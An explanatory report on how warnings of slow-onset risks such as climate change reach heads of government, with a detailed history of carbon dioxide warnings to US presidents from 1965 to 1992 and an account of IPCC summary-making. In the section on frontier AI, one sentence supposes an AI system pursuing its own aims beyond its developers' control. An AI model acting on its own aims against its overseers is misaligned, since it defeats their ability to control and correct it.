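# How technical warnings of slow-onset risks reach senior government decision-makers

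## What is a slow-onset risk, and who has to hear about it?

A slow-onset risk is a danger that builds up gradually and without hostile intent, so that no single event forces a decision. Climate change is the usual example, and others include antibiotic resistance and the long-run effects of some new technologies. Specialists tend to notice such dangers years before politicians do, so whether a government acts in time depends partly on how their findings reach the few people who can commit public money and change the law.

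British officials call slow-onset risks "chronic" and sudden ones "acute". *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines acute risks as discrete events that call for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. It defines chronic risks as long-term challenges that wear away the economy, security or way of life over many years, such as climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of artificial intelligence. In *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2025) said acute risks are likely to occur within the next two to five years.

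The UK Government also assesses acute and chronic risks differently. The register places each acute risk on a grid with five bands of likelihood (from under 0.2% to over 25%) and five grades of impact. A new pandemic has a likelihood of 5–25% and a catastrophic impact. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks and uses scenarios and workshops instead, on the grounds that probability-based assessment works less well for such long-lasting and interconnected problems. Its entry on AI describes current evidence, vulnerabilities, possible futures and links to other risks, but gives no likelihood score. A minister can therefore rank a flood against a power cut but has no comparable number for biodiversity loss.

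"Chronic" is slightly broader than "slow-onset". The British list includes changes in terrorism, organised crime and threats from other states, which develop over years but have hostile people behind them.

### What changes when nobody is attacking

Governments built much of their warning machinery to watch enemies. The United States had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning from 1978 to 2011, and NATO runs an Intelligence Warning System. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study of why warnings succeed or fail, distinguishes strategic warnings of an important emerging threat from tactical warnings of the timing, method, perpetrator and target of a particular attack. There can be no tactical warning of a slow-onset risk, because it has no planned date and no perpetrator whose messages an agency might intercept. An official who waits for a more specific warning may never get one.

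A slow-onset risk such as a melting glacier is in some ways easier to assess than an adversary, who hides preparations and changes plans on discovering a watcher. British assessors look only two years ahead for malicious risks, because those change quickly, and five years ahead for the rest. But without an enemy, it is harder to win support for action. The cause of a slow-onset risk is usually something ordinary and useful, like burning fuel or prescribing antibiotics, so a government that wants to curb it has to impose burdens on its own citizens and firms.

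### The people at the top

The head of government makes the final decision on anything that is expensive or cuts across departments. Ministers hold the budgets and legal powers in their own fields. A chief of staff controls the leader's diary and often which papers the leader sees. The science adviser explains technical findings and vouches for them, which is just as useful. Many countries also have a national security council, where the leader meets senior ministers and officials to discuss threats. A slow-onset risk doesn't clearly belong to any of them. Crises fill a security council's agenda, and a science adviser has access to the leader but seldom has much money or power to act.

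All of them are short of time. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, drew on years of research into warnings about war to explain that warnings are rare for specialists, while leaders hear them from every side. Most of these warnings come with a request for more spending, so leaders learn to look for what the person giving the warning stands to gain. Meyer asks politicians to ring-fence "at least some of their time" for new and serious threats, a modest request that suggests how full their days are.

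### Three routes upward

A warning can reach senior decision-makers through a formal assessment, in which a panel of experts states what is known and how certain it is. The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are the best-known example. Such reports take a long time to write, and their authority comes from the number and standing of the people who agree on the text.

A private briefing is a conversation, a memo or a closed meeting. It is quick, and it depends heavily on personal connections. The most effective warners in Meyer's research tended to have a good track record, decision-makers' personal trust from earlier contact, a feel for the leader's agenda, broadly similar political views and a willingness to take professional risks, though only the track record has much to do with the quality of the analysis.

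In the third route, the agency channel, a department, regulator or intelligence service passes a warning up its own hierarchy. This gives the warning official standing, but more people handle it than on any other route.

In practice, these routes overlap. Meyer's advice to experts whom politicians distrust is to work through scientists who already sit on official committees, or to sign joint statements. The same finding may appear in a panel's report, a departmental submission and a conversation over dinner, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which of them influenced the decision.

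### One warning, step by step

Suppose a chemist at a public laboratory measures a waterproofing compound in river mud. The concentration has risen every year for nine years, and fish in the worst-affected rivers are producing fewer young. The case is imaginary, but the obstacles in it are taken from research on real warnings.

The first step is **detection**. Ikani notes that early signals are often weak or hard to pick out from other information. The chemist has a trend only because someone kept paying for samples in years when they showed nothing interesting. If the programme had ended in its fourth year, there would be no warning to pass on.

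The next step is **assessment**, which means working out whether the compound, warmer water or run-off from farms is harming the fish. Analysts under pressure tend to settle on a single cause even when there are several. The chemist may blame the compound too soon, and the manufacturer will point to the warmer water. Separating the causes could take several more breeding seasons.

Someone then has to condense eighty pages into two, a step called **packaging**. Meyer found that warnings were too often vague or hedged, and he wants experts to state likelihood, timing and scale clearly. But Ikani worries that analysts who hurry, or who simplify to persuade, can lose accuracy. A minister can't act on a sentence about possible effects under certain conditions, but it would be false to say that rivers will definitely be dead within twenty years, even though that would get attention.

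The two pages now reach a **gatekeeper**, an official who decides whether a warning goes higher and how it is worded. There may be several gatekeepers in a row, any of whom can stop it. Superiors sometimes hold warnings back, and rival agencies sometimes withhold what they know from each other. In the imaginary case, the fisheries office has the fish counts and the chemicals regulator has the sales figures, but nobody has compared them. A gatekeeper who stops a warning is not necessarily acting in bad faith, and may have nine other alarming memos to deal with that week. Some people bypass the hierarchy to give their warning. Mukesh Kapila, then a senior United Nations official in Sudan, spoke about Darfur on BBC radio in 2004, at some risk to his career. Captain Brett Crozier of the US Navy lost his post after he copied too many people into an outspoken message about coronavirus on his ship.

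Even if the memo reaches the **decision-maker**, they may not act on it. Ikani observes that people in office tend to leave things as they are, especially when a warning is uncertain and the remedy is costly. They also reason from the last case that looked similar. Meyer suggests that European officials underestimated coronavirus partly because they had planned for influenza, and many remembered that critics had accused Britain of overreacting to swine flu in 2009. The environment minister will likewise remember if the last chemical scare came to nothing.

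Finally, a warning needs a possible **response**, because a minister can believe it fully and still have no way to act on it. Meyer thinks the Imperial College model of the COVID-19 epidemic made such an impression because it showed how deaths might develop under each of the policies then under discussion. But an expert who proposes something politically unthinkable may lose credibility, and lockdowns at first seemed unthinkable in Britain. Even a workable proposal may have to wait for a policy window, a short period when the politics happen to be favourable.

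Timing makes the last step worse. Ikani takes from the intelligence scholar James Wirtz the idea that every warning becomes less useful after a certain point, because defences take time to prepare. At Pearl Harbor the final warning messages arrived on the morning of the attack, when it may have been too late for effective action. Nobody can say when that point comes for the river mud, because each year of delay adds only a little more of the compound.

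### The warning-response gap

The warning-response gap is the difference between receiving a warning and acting on it. The term is associated with George and Holl's *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), a report about preventing conflict. It reflects a complaint that policymakers tend not to take early warnings seriously, let alone act on them. Scholars of military surprise had already been studying the same problem for decades. Ikani cites work including Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor and a 1978 article by Richard Betts. One lesson of this work is that a warning can reach the most senior leaders and still fail because they are busy, distrust the source or have political reasons to ignore it.

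In *Re-casting the Warning-Response-Problem*, Meyer, de Franco and colleagues (2010) proposed treating warning as an act of persuasion, which can be done well or badly. They argued that earlier research had concentrated on better prediction and neglected the conditions under which policymakers notice a warning, accept it, give it priority and respond. They thought it too simple to conclude that the experts were right and the politicians would not listen, and they suspected hindsight bias in many verdicts on inaction. The correct warning is easy to pick out after a disaster, but beforehand it was one of many. Acting on it would have taken money and attention from other problems, created new risks, and perhaps encouraged others to behave more recklessly because they expected to be rescued.

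So a gap does not always mean that someone failed. Ikani's standard seems more useful. A warning succeeds fully if decision-makers receive it in time, are open to it, understand what outcome it describes and see that it is their job to consider a response. They may still reject it, as long as they do so on its substance. By this test, the American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 succeeded with the US administration, which accepted them, even though the invasion went ahead. The French and German governments heard the same warnings and stayed unconvinced, partly because they remembered how wrong American intelligence had been about Iraq.

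Most of this evidence comes from case studies of wars, attacks and one pandemic, and selecting famous surprises favors cases where warnings were ignored. The obstacles inside a bureaucracy probably apply to slow-onset risks too. The advice on urgency may apply less well, because most of the conflict cases involved an approaching crisis that would eventually show who was right.

### Credible, relevant and fair

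A separate body of research started from environmental problems. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003) asked why some scientific efforts affect what people do and others don't. They concluded that such efforts are more likely to work when the information is credible, salient and legitimate all at once. *From regional climate models to usable information* defines information as credible if it meets the scientific community's standards of plausibility and technical adequacy, and salient if it is relevant to what its users need to decide. Information is legitimate if the process that produced it was unbiased and took account of the values and interests of the people concerned.

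Scientists naturally attend to credibility and more easily forget the other two qualities. The imaginary study of river mud could be flawless and still have no effect because it answers a question about sediment chemistry when the minister has to decide on a product licence. It could also fail if the manufacturer points out that nobody asked for its data and a sympathetic official agrees that this was unfair.

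The three qualities can also conflict, as Cash, Clark, Alcock and colleagues discuss in a companion working paper. If the panel on the compound includes two of the manufacturer's chemists, industry will find it fairer but campaigners may find it less believable. Another round of review would strengthen the science but might delay the report until after the licensing decision.

According to *Volcano alert level systems*, Cash and colleagues drew on more than 30 case studies. The companion paper's cases were water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. Heads of government may well judge assessments in the same way, but this is an extrapolation because they work in a very different setting.

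### Is frontier AI a slow-onset risk at all?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. British officials have classed its risks as chronic since at least 2023, when they left both it and climate change out of the public register. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, pointed out that year that AI also has acute effects, such as accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation. The government's later *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes both kinds of risk. Its AI entry covers lost jobs and the concentration of economic power, which would develop over years, but it also links frontier AI to acute events, namely cyberattacks and attacks with biological weapons.

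A slow-onset risk has a cause that builds up gradually, though its harm may arrive suddenly. Carbon dioxide accumulates over decades, and climate change is still considered a slow-onset risk even though a flood it makes more likely can come overnight. AI seems similar, because capabilities grow from one model to the next and no single release forces a government to make a decision. The possibility of sudden harm makes it harder to resolve what is often called the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for proof that may come too late.

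The comparison with climate is weak in two ways, though, the first of which is speed. The *Chronic Risks Analysis*, citing a 2023 British review, says the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. That is growth of eight to sixteen times a year, far faster than any greenhouse gas accumulates. The term "slow-onset" fits AI only in the sense that no event forces a decision, and it is misleading about how fast AI is developing.

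The other is intent. A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software is a familiar kind of adversary, and police and intelligence services know roughly how to look for one. This report therefore doesn't cover intelligence that a particular group is planning a particular attack, even if the plan relies on AI. It does cover warnings that AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety measures, that accidents are becoming more serious, or that work and institutions may change faster than people can adjust. It also covers the general warning that better models make attacks easier, since that warning isn't about a particular attacker or date.

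An AI system that pursued its own aims would be hard to classify, because it might behave like an enemy even though nobody meant to create one. Warnings about this possibility are closer to warnings of slow-onset risks, because they concern how developers build and control their systems, and officials would have to act on them before they saw any hostile behaviour.

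## How did the carbon dioxide warning reach American presidents?

The warning about carbon dioxide left an unusually full paper trail in Washington. From 1965 onwards it travelled by all three routes, and archivists have since found many of the memos, some of the replies and, in one case, a stamp recording that the president had seen the page. Yet no president signed a climate treaty until 1992, and that treaty set no binding limit on emissions. Some people think the delay occurred because presidents did not know about the warning. Others think presidents knew but were advised to study the problem further, or knew but organised interests prevailed. The documents are good enough to test these explanations, provided one tracks who read each document.

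### Johnson and his science advisers, 1965

The oceanographer Roger Revelle did much to bring the problem to Washington's attention. In the 1950s his research convinced him that the oceans would probably not absorb all the carbon dioxide that industry was producing. He told officials and journalists before publishing the result, and he testified to a congressional committee that severe climate shocks might follow within a century. By the end of the decade, according to *Government*, Weart's (2018) history of climate science and the American state, the few people in Congress and the bureaucracy who cared about weather science were vaguely aware of a risk.

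The warning then moved slowly through the bureaucracy. In 1963 the Conservation Foundation, a philanthropic body, published a summary of an expert conference on carbon dioxide. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare relied on it in 1964 for a chapter on air pollution, written for an interdepartmental committee on atmospheric science. That committee reported to a council led by Donald Hornig, President Lyndon Johnson's science adviser. On 13 January 1965 Hornig sent Johnson a memo about the work of the President's Science Advisory Committee and listed the effects of carbon dioxide on climate as one of the topics. DeSmog (2024), an advocacy news site that covers the fossil fuel industry, traced this path through archives and believes the memo is the earliest known warning to a president.

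Hornig had suggested that Johnson thank the committee's members, and Johnson's letters to them are dated the next day. DeSmog takes this as a sign that Johnson read the memo. That inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence that he noticed carbon dioxide, which took up only a few words in a list. Better evidence is Johnson's February 1965 message to Congress on conservation and natural beauty, which mentioned in one sentence the steady increase in carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels. The message went out in his name, though presidents seldom draft such messages alone.

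The full assessment, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), was published by the President's Science Advisory Committee that November. It dealt mostly with familiar pollution, such as sewage, pesticides and smog. Carbon dioxide had its own appendix, the fourth of eleven written by specialist subpanels. Revelle chaired the carbon dioxide subpanel, and its members included Charles David Keeling, whose instruments in Hawaii and at the South Pole had made it possible to measure the gas precisely.

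The subpanel had quite firm evidence that carbon dioxide was increasing. Some fifteen thousand readings showed a rise of 1.36% between 1958 and 1963. The fuel burned in those years was enough to add about twice that much, so roughly half of the gas was staying in the air. Combined with United Nations projections of fuel use, this implied a concentration in 2000 about 25% above the nineteenth-century level.

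The estimate of warming was much less certain than the estimate of carbon dioxide. The subpanel took a range of 0.6 to 4°C from a calculation published in 1963. The low figure assumed that the amount of water vapour in the air would stay the same, and the high figure assumed that warmer air would hold more vapour, which also traps heat. The subpanel thought the calculation probably overstated the warming because it left out the way rising air carries heat upwards. Recent temperatures didn't support the warning either, so it rested on theory. The world had warmed by about half a degree between 1885 and 1940 and had then cooled slightly, even though more than 40% of the increase in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels came after 1940. The subpanel concluded that other causes of variation were partly hiding the effect.

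The scientists asked only for decades of further measurement and for better computer models, which they hoped would give useful predictions within two or three years. They did not suggest burning less fuel in their conclusions. The only remedy whose cost they estimated was scattering small reflective particles over the oceans, at about $500 million a year for a 1% change in the amount of sunlight reflected.

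Johnson released the report with a signed letter of 5 November. He asked departments to consider the recommendations and report back, and he wanted more scientists and engineers to work on pollution. His letter doesn't mention carbon dioxide. The White House press release gave the 25% figure but, as DeSmog points out, omitted the gas's possible effects on the climate. The public learned from newspapers such as the *Miami Herald* that polar ice might melt and flood cities. So Johnson had put his name to the fact that fossil fuels were changing the air. He probably understood that this might be dangerous, but the documents don't prove it, and nobody had asked him for a decision about fuel.

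The subpanel's forecast was good. It predicted that carbon dioxide would increase by 14 to 30% by 2000, counting all the fuel burned since 1860, and the actual increase on that basis was in the upper half of the range. A common way of checking the forecast uses the wrong comparison. The Bay Planning Coalition (2015) compares the range with an actual rise of 15.5%, but that figure appears to start in 1965.

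### Moynihan's memo and the reply, 1969–1971

Richard Nixon's White House received the 1965 findings second-hand. On 17 September 1969 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a sociologist who advised Nixon on urban affairs, wrote a short private memo to his colleague John Ehrlichman, the president's domestic policy adviser. Neither man was a scientist.

Moynihan (1969) explained the greenhouse effect in a few lines. He wrote that a 25% rise in carbon dioxide by 2000 could warm the earth's surface by 7°F (about 4°C) and raise the sea by ten feet. "Goodbye New York," he added. "Goodbye Washington, for that matter." He admitted that the measurements were poor and that dust in the air might cool the planet instead. But he left out much of the uncertainty about the warming, since 7°F was the top of the subpanel's range and he didn't mention the bottom, which was about 1°F. The conclusions of the 1965 report,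 which he attached for Ehrlichman, gave no figure for temperature or sea level and said it was still impossible to predict the effects quantitatively.

His request was far smaller than his warning. He thought the administration ought to get involved, suggested NATO as a suitable forum, and proposed a worldwide monitoring system as perhaps the first step. He mentioned ending the burning of fossil fuels only in brackets, as an example of a conceivable mammoth effort. He also expected the problem to seize the imagination of people normally indifferent to such things. PBS's annotated copy of the memo, *This government memo warned of climate change in 1969*, notes that he was wrong and that indifference has been the bigger obstacle.

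The known reply came four months later from Hubert Heffner, deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology, to whom Moynihan had copied the memo. Heffner (1970) joked about two classes of "doom-sayers", one expecting dust to turn everyone into "snow-tripping mastodons" and the other expecting people to grow gills. But he agreed that the possible consequences were large enough that it was important to find out the truth. He was asking Robert White, the government's senior weather official, to give the problem some attention, and he planned to use it as an example in a speech to engineers. The National Security Archive, which published the exchange in *The "Carbon Dioxide Problem"* (2024), found no record of whether either happened.

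None of these papers shows that Nixon saw the memo. According to a historian quoted by the National Security Archive, he had handed environmental policy to Ehrlichman and told him to "keep me out of trouble on environmental issues". Ehrlichman was therefore a gatekeeper whose job was to keep the president out of trouble, and a warning about the distant future posed no political risk in 1969. Nixon privately told Henry Ford II that environmental predictions were greatly exaggerated.

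The subject did keep reaching people around Nixon. In July 1970 his aide John Whitaker received a draft chapter on climate from the new Council on Environmental Quality, a small body in the president's own office, and called the problem "particularly hairy". The law required the president to send the council's annual report to Congress, so Nixon transmitted a discussion of climate change that he may never have read. *Climate Change and the Clean Air Act of 1970 Part I* (Oreskes, Lanier-Christensen and colleagues, 2023) collects this and much similar evidence to show that officials and legislators talked about carbon dioxide more widely than later judges assumed. The article supports a legal case for the government's power to regulate greenhouse gases, so its writers had a reason to look for awareness wherever they could find it. Still, the documents are real, and they make it hard to argue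 that nobody in Nixon's White House had heard of the problem.

In December 1971 Heffner's old office drew up a plan for international monitoring stations and remote sensing by laser, close to what Moynihan had wanted. The office called the benefits of one part "immense but not quantifiable". Edward David, the head of the office, authorised the plan, but Inside Climate News' *Nixon Advisers’ Climate Research Plan* counts it as another lost chance. David went on to run Exxon's research company from 1977 to 1986, where he approved a project that measured carbon dioxide from an oil tanker. In 2012 he signed a newspaper article arguing that there was no need to panic about global warming.

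### Press's memo to Carter, 1977

By the mid-1970s, the carbon dioxide warning had become part of the debate over energy policy. The oil crisis had made coal attractive, and in March 1975 Michael MacCracken, a physicist at a government laboratory, wrote to a colleague urging energy planners to consider carbon dioxide. In 1977, four months after Jimmy Carter's inauguration, James Liverman of the federal energy research agency wrote to a director in the president's budget office. He reported a feeling among scientists that rising carbon dioxide would very probably be the most serious human impact on the global environment. The American Institute of Physics' *Climate Change in the 1970s* follows this campaign through the papers of William Elliott, a scientist involved in it. The campaign persuaded the budget office to fund a carbon dioxide research programme, which the new Department of Energy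 ran from 1978.

Frank Press, a geophysicist and President Carter's science adviser, could go to the president directly. On 7 July 1977 he sent Carter a single page titled *Release of Fossil CO2 and the Possibility of a Catastrophic Climate Change* (Press, 1977). He wrote that carbon dioxide was 12% above its pre-industrial level and might reach 1.5 to 2 times that level within sixty years, which would warm the world by 0.5 to 5°C. He added that warming at the top of that range would exceed the normal swing between an ice age and a warm period, and that crops might fail on a large scale.

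Press then explained why waiting was risky. The effects would become evident only some time after 2000, and no country could change its energy supply quickly, so the situation might get out of control before any remedy worked. Press had thus described the evidence dilemma to a president in 1977, yet in his last paragraph he told Carter that present knowledge "does not justify emergency action" to limit fossil fuels in the near term. He wanted the government to consider the hazard in its long-term energy strategy, be ready to use more nuclear power, and fund basic research on solar and other renewable energy. If Carter agreed, Press would work with other agencies on options for research and development.

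A stamp at the top of this memo shows that Carter saw it, according to Portside's *The 1977 White House Climate Memo That Should Have Changed the World*. James Schlesinger, who became the first Secretary of Energy that summer, attached a note arguing that the policy implications were "still too uncertain to warrant Presidential involvement and policy initiatives". Portside infers from how little Carter did afterwards that he seems to have taken this advice.

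By Ikani's standard, the warning came close to full success. Carter received it in good time from an adviser he respected, and it described the outcome clearly. Schlesinger did not dispute the science in the note, but he questioned whether the problem was the president's job yet. That is the last of Ikani's conditions and perhaps the easiest to attack when the danger is slow, because involving the president can always wait another year.

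Press still got much of what he asked for, including the carbon dioxide programme and a national climate research programme, set up by a law Carter signed in 1978. But Carter's energy plan of April 1977 called for far more coal. Stuart Eizenstat, his chief domestic policy adviser, later explained that Carter was trying both to conserve energy and to encourage domestic oil and gas, because dependence on foreign oil looked dangerous. For Eizenstat, the memo was a "transformational moment", and twenty years later he led the American negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol. This delayed effect would be easy to miss in a study that covered only what Carter did next.

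The National Academy of Sciences published its own report later that month, as Press had told Carter it would. The report's *Overview and Recommendations* said that reliable estimates of the climatic changes might take decades to obtain. The Academy also noted that moving from one main energy source to another takes several decades. A government that waited for reliable estimates before starting that move would finish it in the middle of the twenty-first century.

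### Two reviews in 1979

In July 1979 Revelle, Keeling, the ecologist George Woodwell and Gordon MacDonald, who had sat on Johnson's advisory committee in 1965, reported to the Council on Environmental Quality. They went further than the earlier reports and expected significant warming within decades unless governments acted immediately. They objected in particular to making synthetic fuels from coal and oil shale, because these fuels give off more carbon dioxide than ordinary oil for the same energy. Carter proposed a huge synthetic fuels programme the same month. The council sympathised with the scientists and was part of the Executive Office of the President, but it didn't run energy policy.

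Press had asked the Academy to check whether the science was sound. (Climate Files, an online document archive, records the request as coming from Carter's Executive Office.) The meteorologist Jule Charney led the review, and his group met for less than a week at Woods Hole in Massachusetts. They compared existing models from two teams, one led by Syukuro Manabe and the other by James Hansen of NASA, rather than building a new one. They also searched for any neglected process that might cancel the warming, but found none that would. They estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C.

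In 1977 Press had given Carter an estimated range of warming in which the top was ten times the bottom. In the Charney report's range, the top was three times the bottom, and the lower end was no longer small enough to ignore. The comparison is rough, because Press allowed for less than a doubling of carbon dioxide and Charney's group meant the warming once the climate had fully adjusted. Even so, the width of the range was a weaker objection in 1979 than it had been in 1977. The Charney group kept to the science, as Press had asked, and did not address policy. Carter's energy plans did not change.

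Scientists disagreed about what to tell politicians. Wallace Broecker, another member of Revelle's 1965 subpanel, wrote to Senator Paul Tsongas in 1980 that carbon dioxide "should not become an immediate ingredient in energy policy decisions". He expected a large change that people would notice all over the planet, and he wanted as much research as possible so that scientists could make a convincing case for limits on coal. Elliott was more pessimistic. He wrote privately that no amount of preaching would persuade the public to accept a lower standard of living now because of a few degrees of warming in fifty years, and that no politician would support drastic measures without a substitute fuel.

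### Reagan and the two reports of October 1983

Ronald Reagan had promised to shrink the Department of Energy, and soon after his inauguration in 1981 his administration sharply cut the carbon dioxide programme. Scientists who disagreed about nearly everything else in the programme were shocked, according to the American Institute of Physics. The cut matters to the question of why presidents did so little, because every White House until then had at least been told that research was the sensible response.

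Congress had already ordered another review. The Energy Security Act of 1980, the law that launched Carter's synthetic fuels, also asked the National Academy to study what they would do to the climate. William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, chaired the committee, and its report, *Changing Climate*, came out in October 1983. A few days earlier the Environmental Protection Agency had released a study by its own staff called *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?*

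The two reports shared most of their science, including Charney's range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and both expected substantial warming in the twenty-first century. The agency's analysts expected warming to reach 2°C around 2040. They found that even a worldwide tax that tripled or quadrupled the price of fossil fuels would delay this by only about five years, and that a complete ban on coal from 2000 would delay it by about fifteen. They concluded that governments should start preparing at once for a warmer world. Nierenberg's committee also expected people to adapt, but thought they had time. It described its attitude as one of caution rather than panic, recommended research and monitoring, and opposed any early move away from fossil fuels.

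The two reports contained similar physics and, oddly, similar doubts about prevention, but they differed in how urgent they made the situation sound. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, called the agency's report unnecessarily alarmist and pointed to the Academy's as the better guide. Having two official reports let him choose the one that recommended less action, which also came from the more prestigious body. His comments don't show whether Reagan read either report.

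Historians still disagree about Nierenberg's part in this. Naomi Oreskes and two co-authors argued that he had framed the report to play down the danger, giving more weight to the committee's economists than to its physical scientists. Nierenberg's son and other researchers reviewed the committee's papers and replied that its members had broadly agreed with the conclusions, which were in line with mainstream opinion at the time. Broecker's letter to Tsongas gives the second view some support, since Broecker had offered much the same advice three years earlier, independently of Nierenberg.

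### Hansen, Sununu and the treaty, 1988–1992

On 23 June 1988, during a heatwave and a severe drought, Hansen told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. The main change since 1965 was that he could point to warming that had already happened, whereas Revelle's subpanel had to explain a slight cooling. His audience was also different, because he was testifying publicly to senators in front of television cameras. The story was on the front page of the *New York Times* the next morning, so White House staff could not have kept it from the president.

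Global warming became an election issue in the summer of 1988. George H. W. Bush, then vice president and the Republican candidate, promised in August to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", so he must have known about the problem when he took office in January 1989. His administration was soon divided over it. William Reilly, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, favoured a stronger American position, but John Sununu, the chief of staff, did not. That spring, the White House budget office altered Hansen's written testimony to another Senate committee.

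Sununu had an engineering doctorate and distrusted the climate models on technical grounds. He found support in a 1989 report by the George C. Marshall Institute, a small think tank that three physicists had founded in 1984 to defend Reagan's missile defence programme. The three included Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz, who, as president of the National Academy, had sat on the committee that issued the 1965 report. The physicists argued that changes in the sun could explain much of the past warming and might soon cool the planet. They briefed White House staff in person, and Sununu used their report to oppose proposals to limit emissions.

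In form, the institute's warning about bad policy was a model private briefing. The people who gave it had several of the advantages that Meyer found in effective warners, including distinguished records and the same politics as their audience. But most climate scientists thought they were wrong about the sun, and in 1990 the newly formed Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave governments a very different assessment.

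Bush signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, and the Senate approved it that October. The convention's objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate. Other governments had wanted rich countries to commit to returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States would not accept that as an obligation, so the negotiators reduced it to an aim. Sununu had left the White House in December 1991, before this compromise, so he can't have been the only obstacle.

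### Testing the explanations

The idea that presidents did not know is easiest to check, because it depends on what each of them saw.

| President | What he himself saw, said or signed | What reached his staff |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Message to Congress mentioning carbon dioxide; signed letter releasing the 1965 report | Hornig's work on the problem, and the appendix by Revelle's subpanel |
| Nixon | Formally sent Congress a report with a chapter on climate; no sign that he saw Moynihan's memo | Moynihan's memo, Heffner's reply, Whitaker's draft chapter, the 1971 monitoring plan |
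| Carter | Press's memo, stamped as seen, with Schlesinger's note | Liverman's letter to the budget office; the two reviews of 1979 |
| Reagan | Nothing certain about the 1983 reports | Both reports, on which Keyworth commented |
| Bush | Campaign promise of 1988; signed the convention in 1992 | The Marshall Institute's briefing |

Ignorance is a possible explanation for Nixon and, less plausibly, for Reagan's first years, but not for Carter or Bush. It may partly explain Johnson, who knew about the gas but may not have thought much about the consequences. Even if Ehrlichman had passed the memo on to Nixon, it might have changed little, because it requested monitoring stations.

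The next explanation is that the advice was to study more, which fits the years up to 1980 very well. Revelle's subpanel, Moynihan, Heffner, Press and Broecker all took the danger seriously, and the immediate steps they recommended were measurement, modelling or research on new energy sources. The four scientists of 1979 are the clear exception, and they reported to a council that had no power over fuel. It seems unfair to accuse Johnson or Carter of ignoring advice to cut emissions when their own science advisers never gave it.

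But a sincere belief in the need for more research does not fully explain the response. Advisers know roughly what a president can accept, and some may have asked for research because they thought nothing more was possible. Elliott's private letter suggests this kind of resignation, though he was not advising a president. Americans were also still dying in episodes of ordinary smog, and the legal scholar Jack Lienke, whom Portside quotes, finds it unsurprising that legislators cared more about pollutants with known victims. Officials who really believed that more research was the answer would have protected it, but governments did not reliably follow even the advice to study the problem. Heffner's inquiries left no trace, the 1971 monitoring plan lapsed, and Reagan cut the programme Carter had started.

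According to DeSmog, Johnson's pollution task force predicted "overt and covert" opposition from industry and named the manufacturers', chemical and car makers' associations. But the task force was writing about federal pollution controls in general. The memos of 1969 and 1977 contain no sign of companies lobbying against climate policy, and there was hardly any climate policy to lobby against. DeSmog dates the oil and gas companies' campaign of denial to the late 1980s. Schlesinger's reason for caution was uncertainty, and Eizenstat remembered a conflict between two public goals. Fossil fuels strongly influenced Carter's choices, but mainly because the whole economy ran on them.

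The explanation is stronger from 1981, although "organised interests" does not quite describe what changed. Weart describes how a technical question became caught up in a fight between environmentalists and conservatives who opposed regulation. The founders of the Marshall Institute took part out of conviction, and so, as far as anyone can tell, did Sununu. Industry groups joined in 1989, forming a coalition to oppose limits on emissions. Because their interests and the conservatives' beliefs both led them to oppose regulation, it is hard to say how much each contributed to Bush's position.

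Bush's choice differed in kind from Carter's. Carter's science adviser had sent him one page advising against emergency action, and his energy chief had sent a note advising him not to do anything himself. By 1992 Bush had an international assessment, a head of the Environmental Protection Agency who wanted a stronger commitment, and a draft treaty in which other governments had proposed a specific date and emissions level. He knew what he was being asked to do and declined the binding part.

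## What do formal assessment reports carry, and what do they lose?

The international assessment available to George H. W. Bush in 1992 came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies had set up in 1988. The panel has 195 member governments and works far more slowly than the Charney group of 1979. It finished its six assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). Scientists read the published literature and judge what it shows, but the panel does no research of its own. Each assessment fills three volumes, which few ministers will read. Ministers and their advisers are more likely to see the Summary for Policymakers, a few dozen pages that governments have agreed line by line.

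### How the climate panel makes a summary

Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC 2013), work on a report begins with a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline. Governments, observer organisations and the panel's elected officers, known as the Bureau, nominate the participants. Governments then decide in plenary whether to commission the report and set its scope, schedule and budget. The outline contains little more than chapter titles and bullet points, but delegates examine it closely. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on her observation of the panel's plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, describes delegates weighing single terms and sometimes opposing a mention of "fossil fuel". The report's authors still have considerable freedom in how they treat each heading.

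Governments and observer organisations also send in lists of experts. Each of the three working groups, on physical science, impacts and emissions reduction, has a Bureau that chooses its authors. The Bureau looks for a range of views and regions, and normally wants at least two authors from developing countries. This range helps make the report legitimate in Cash and colleagues' sense, though it may have a drawback. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) argues that ties between authors and governments of the same nationality can bias the text.

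The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on it. Experts and governments then have at least eight weeks to review a second draft and a draft of the summary. Each government sends one combined set of comments. The fifth assessment's volume on reducing emissions drew more than 38,000 comments, and the authors had to respond to every one. Governments then send written comments on the revised summary. By then the authors know which sentences will be contentious. De Pryck found that they check whether they can defend each one and sometimes censor themselves.

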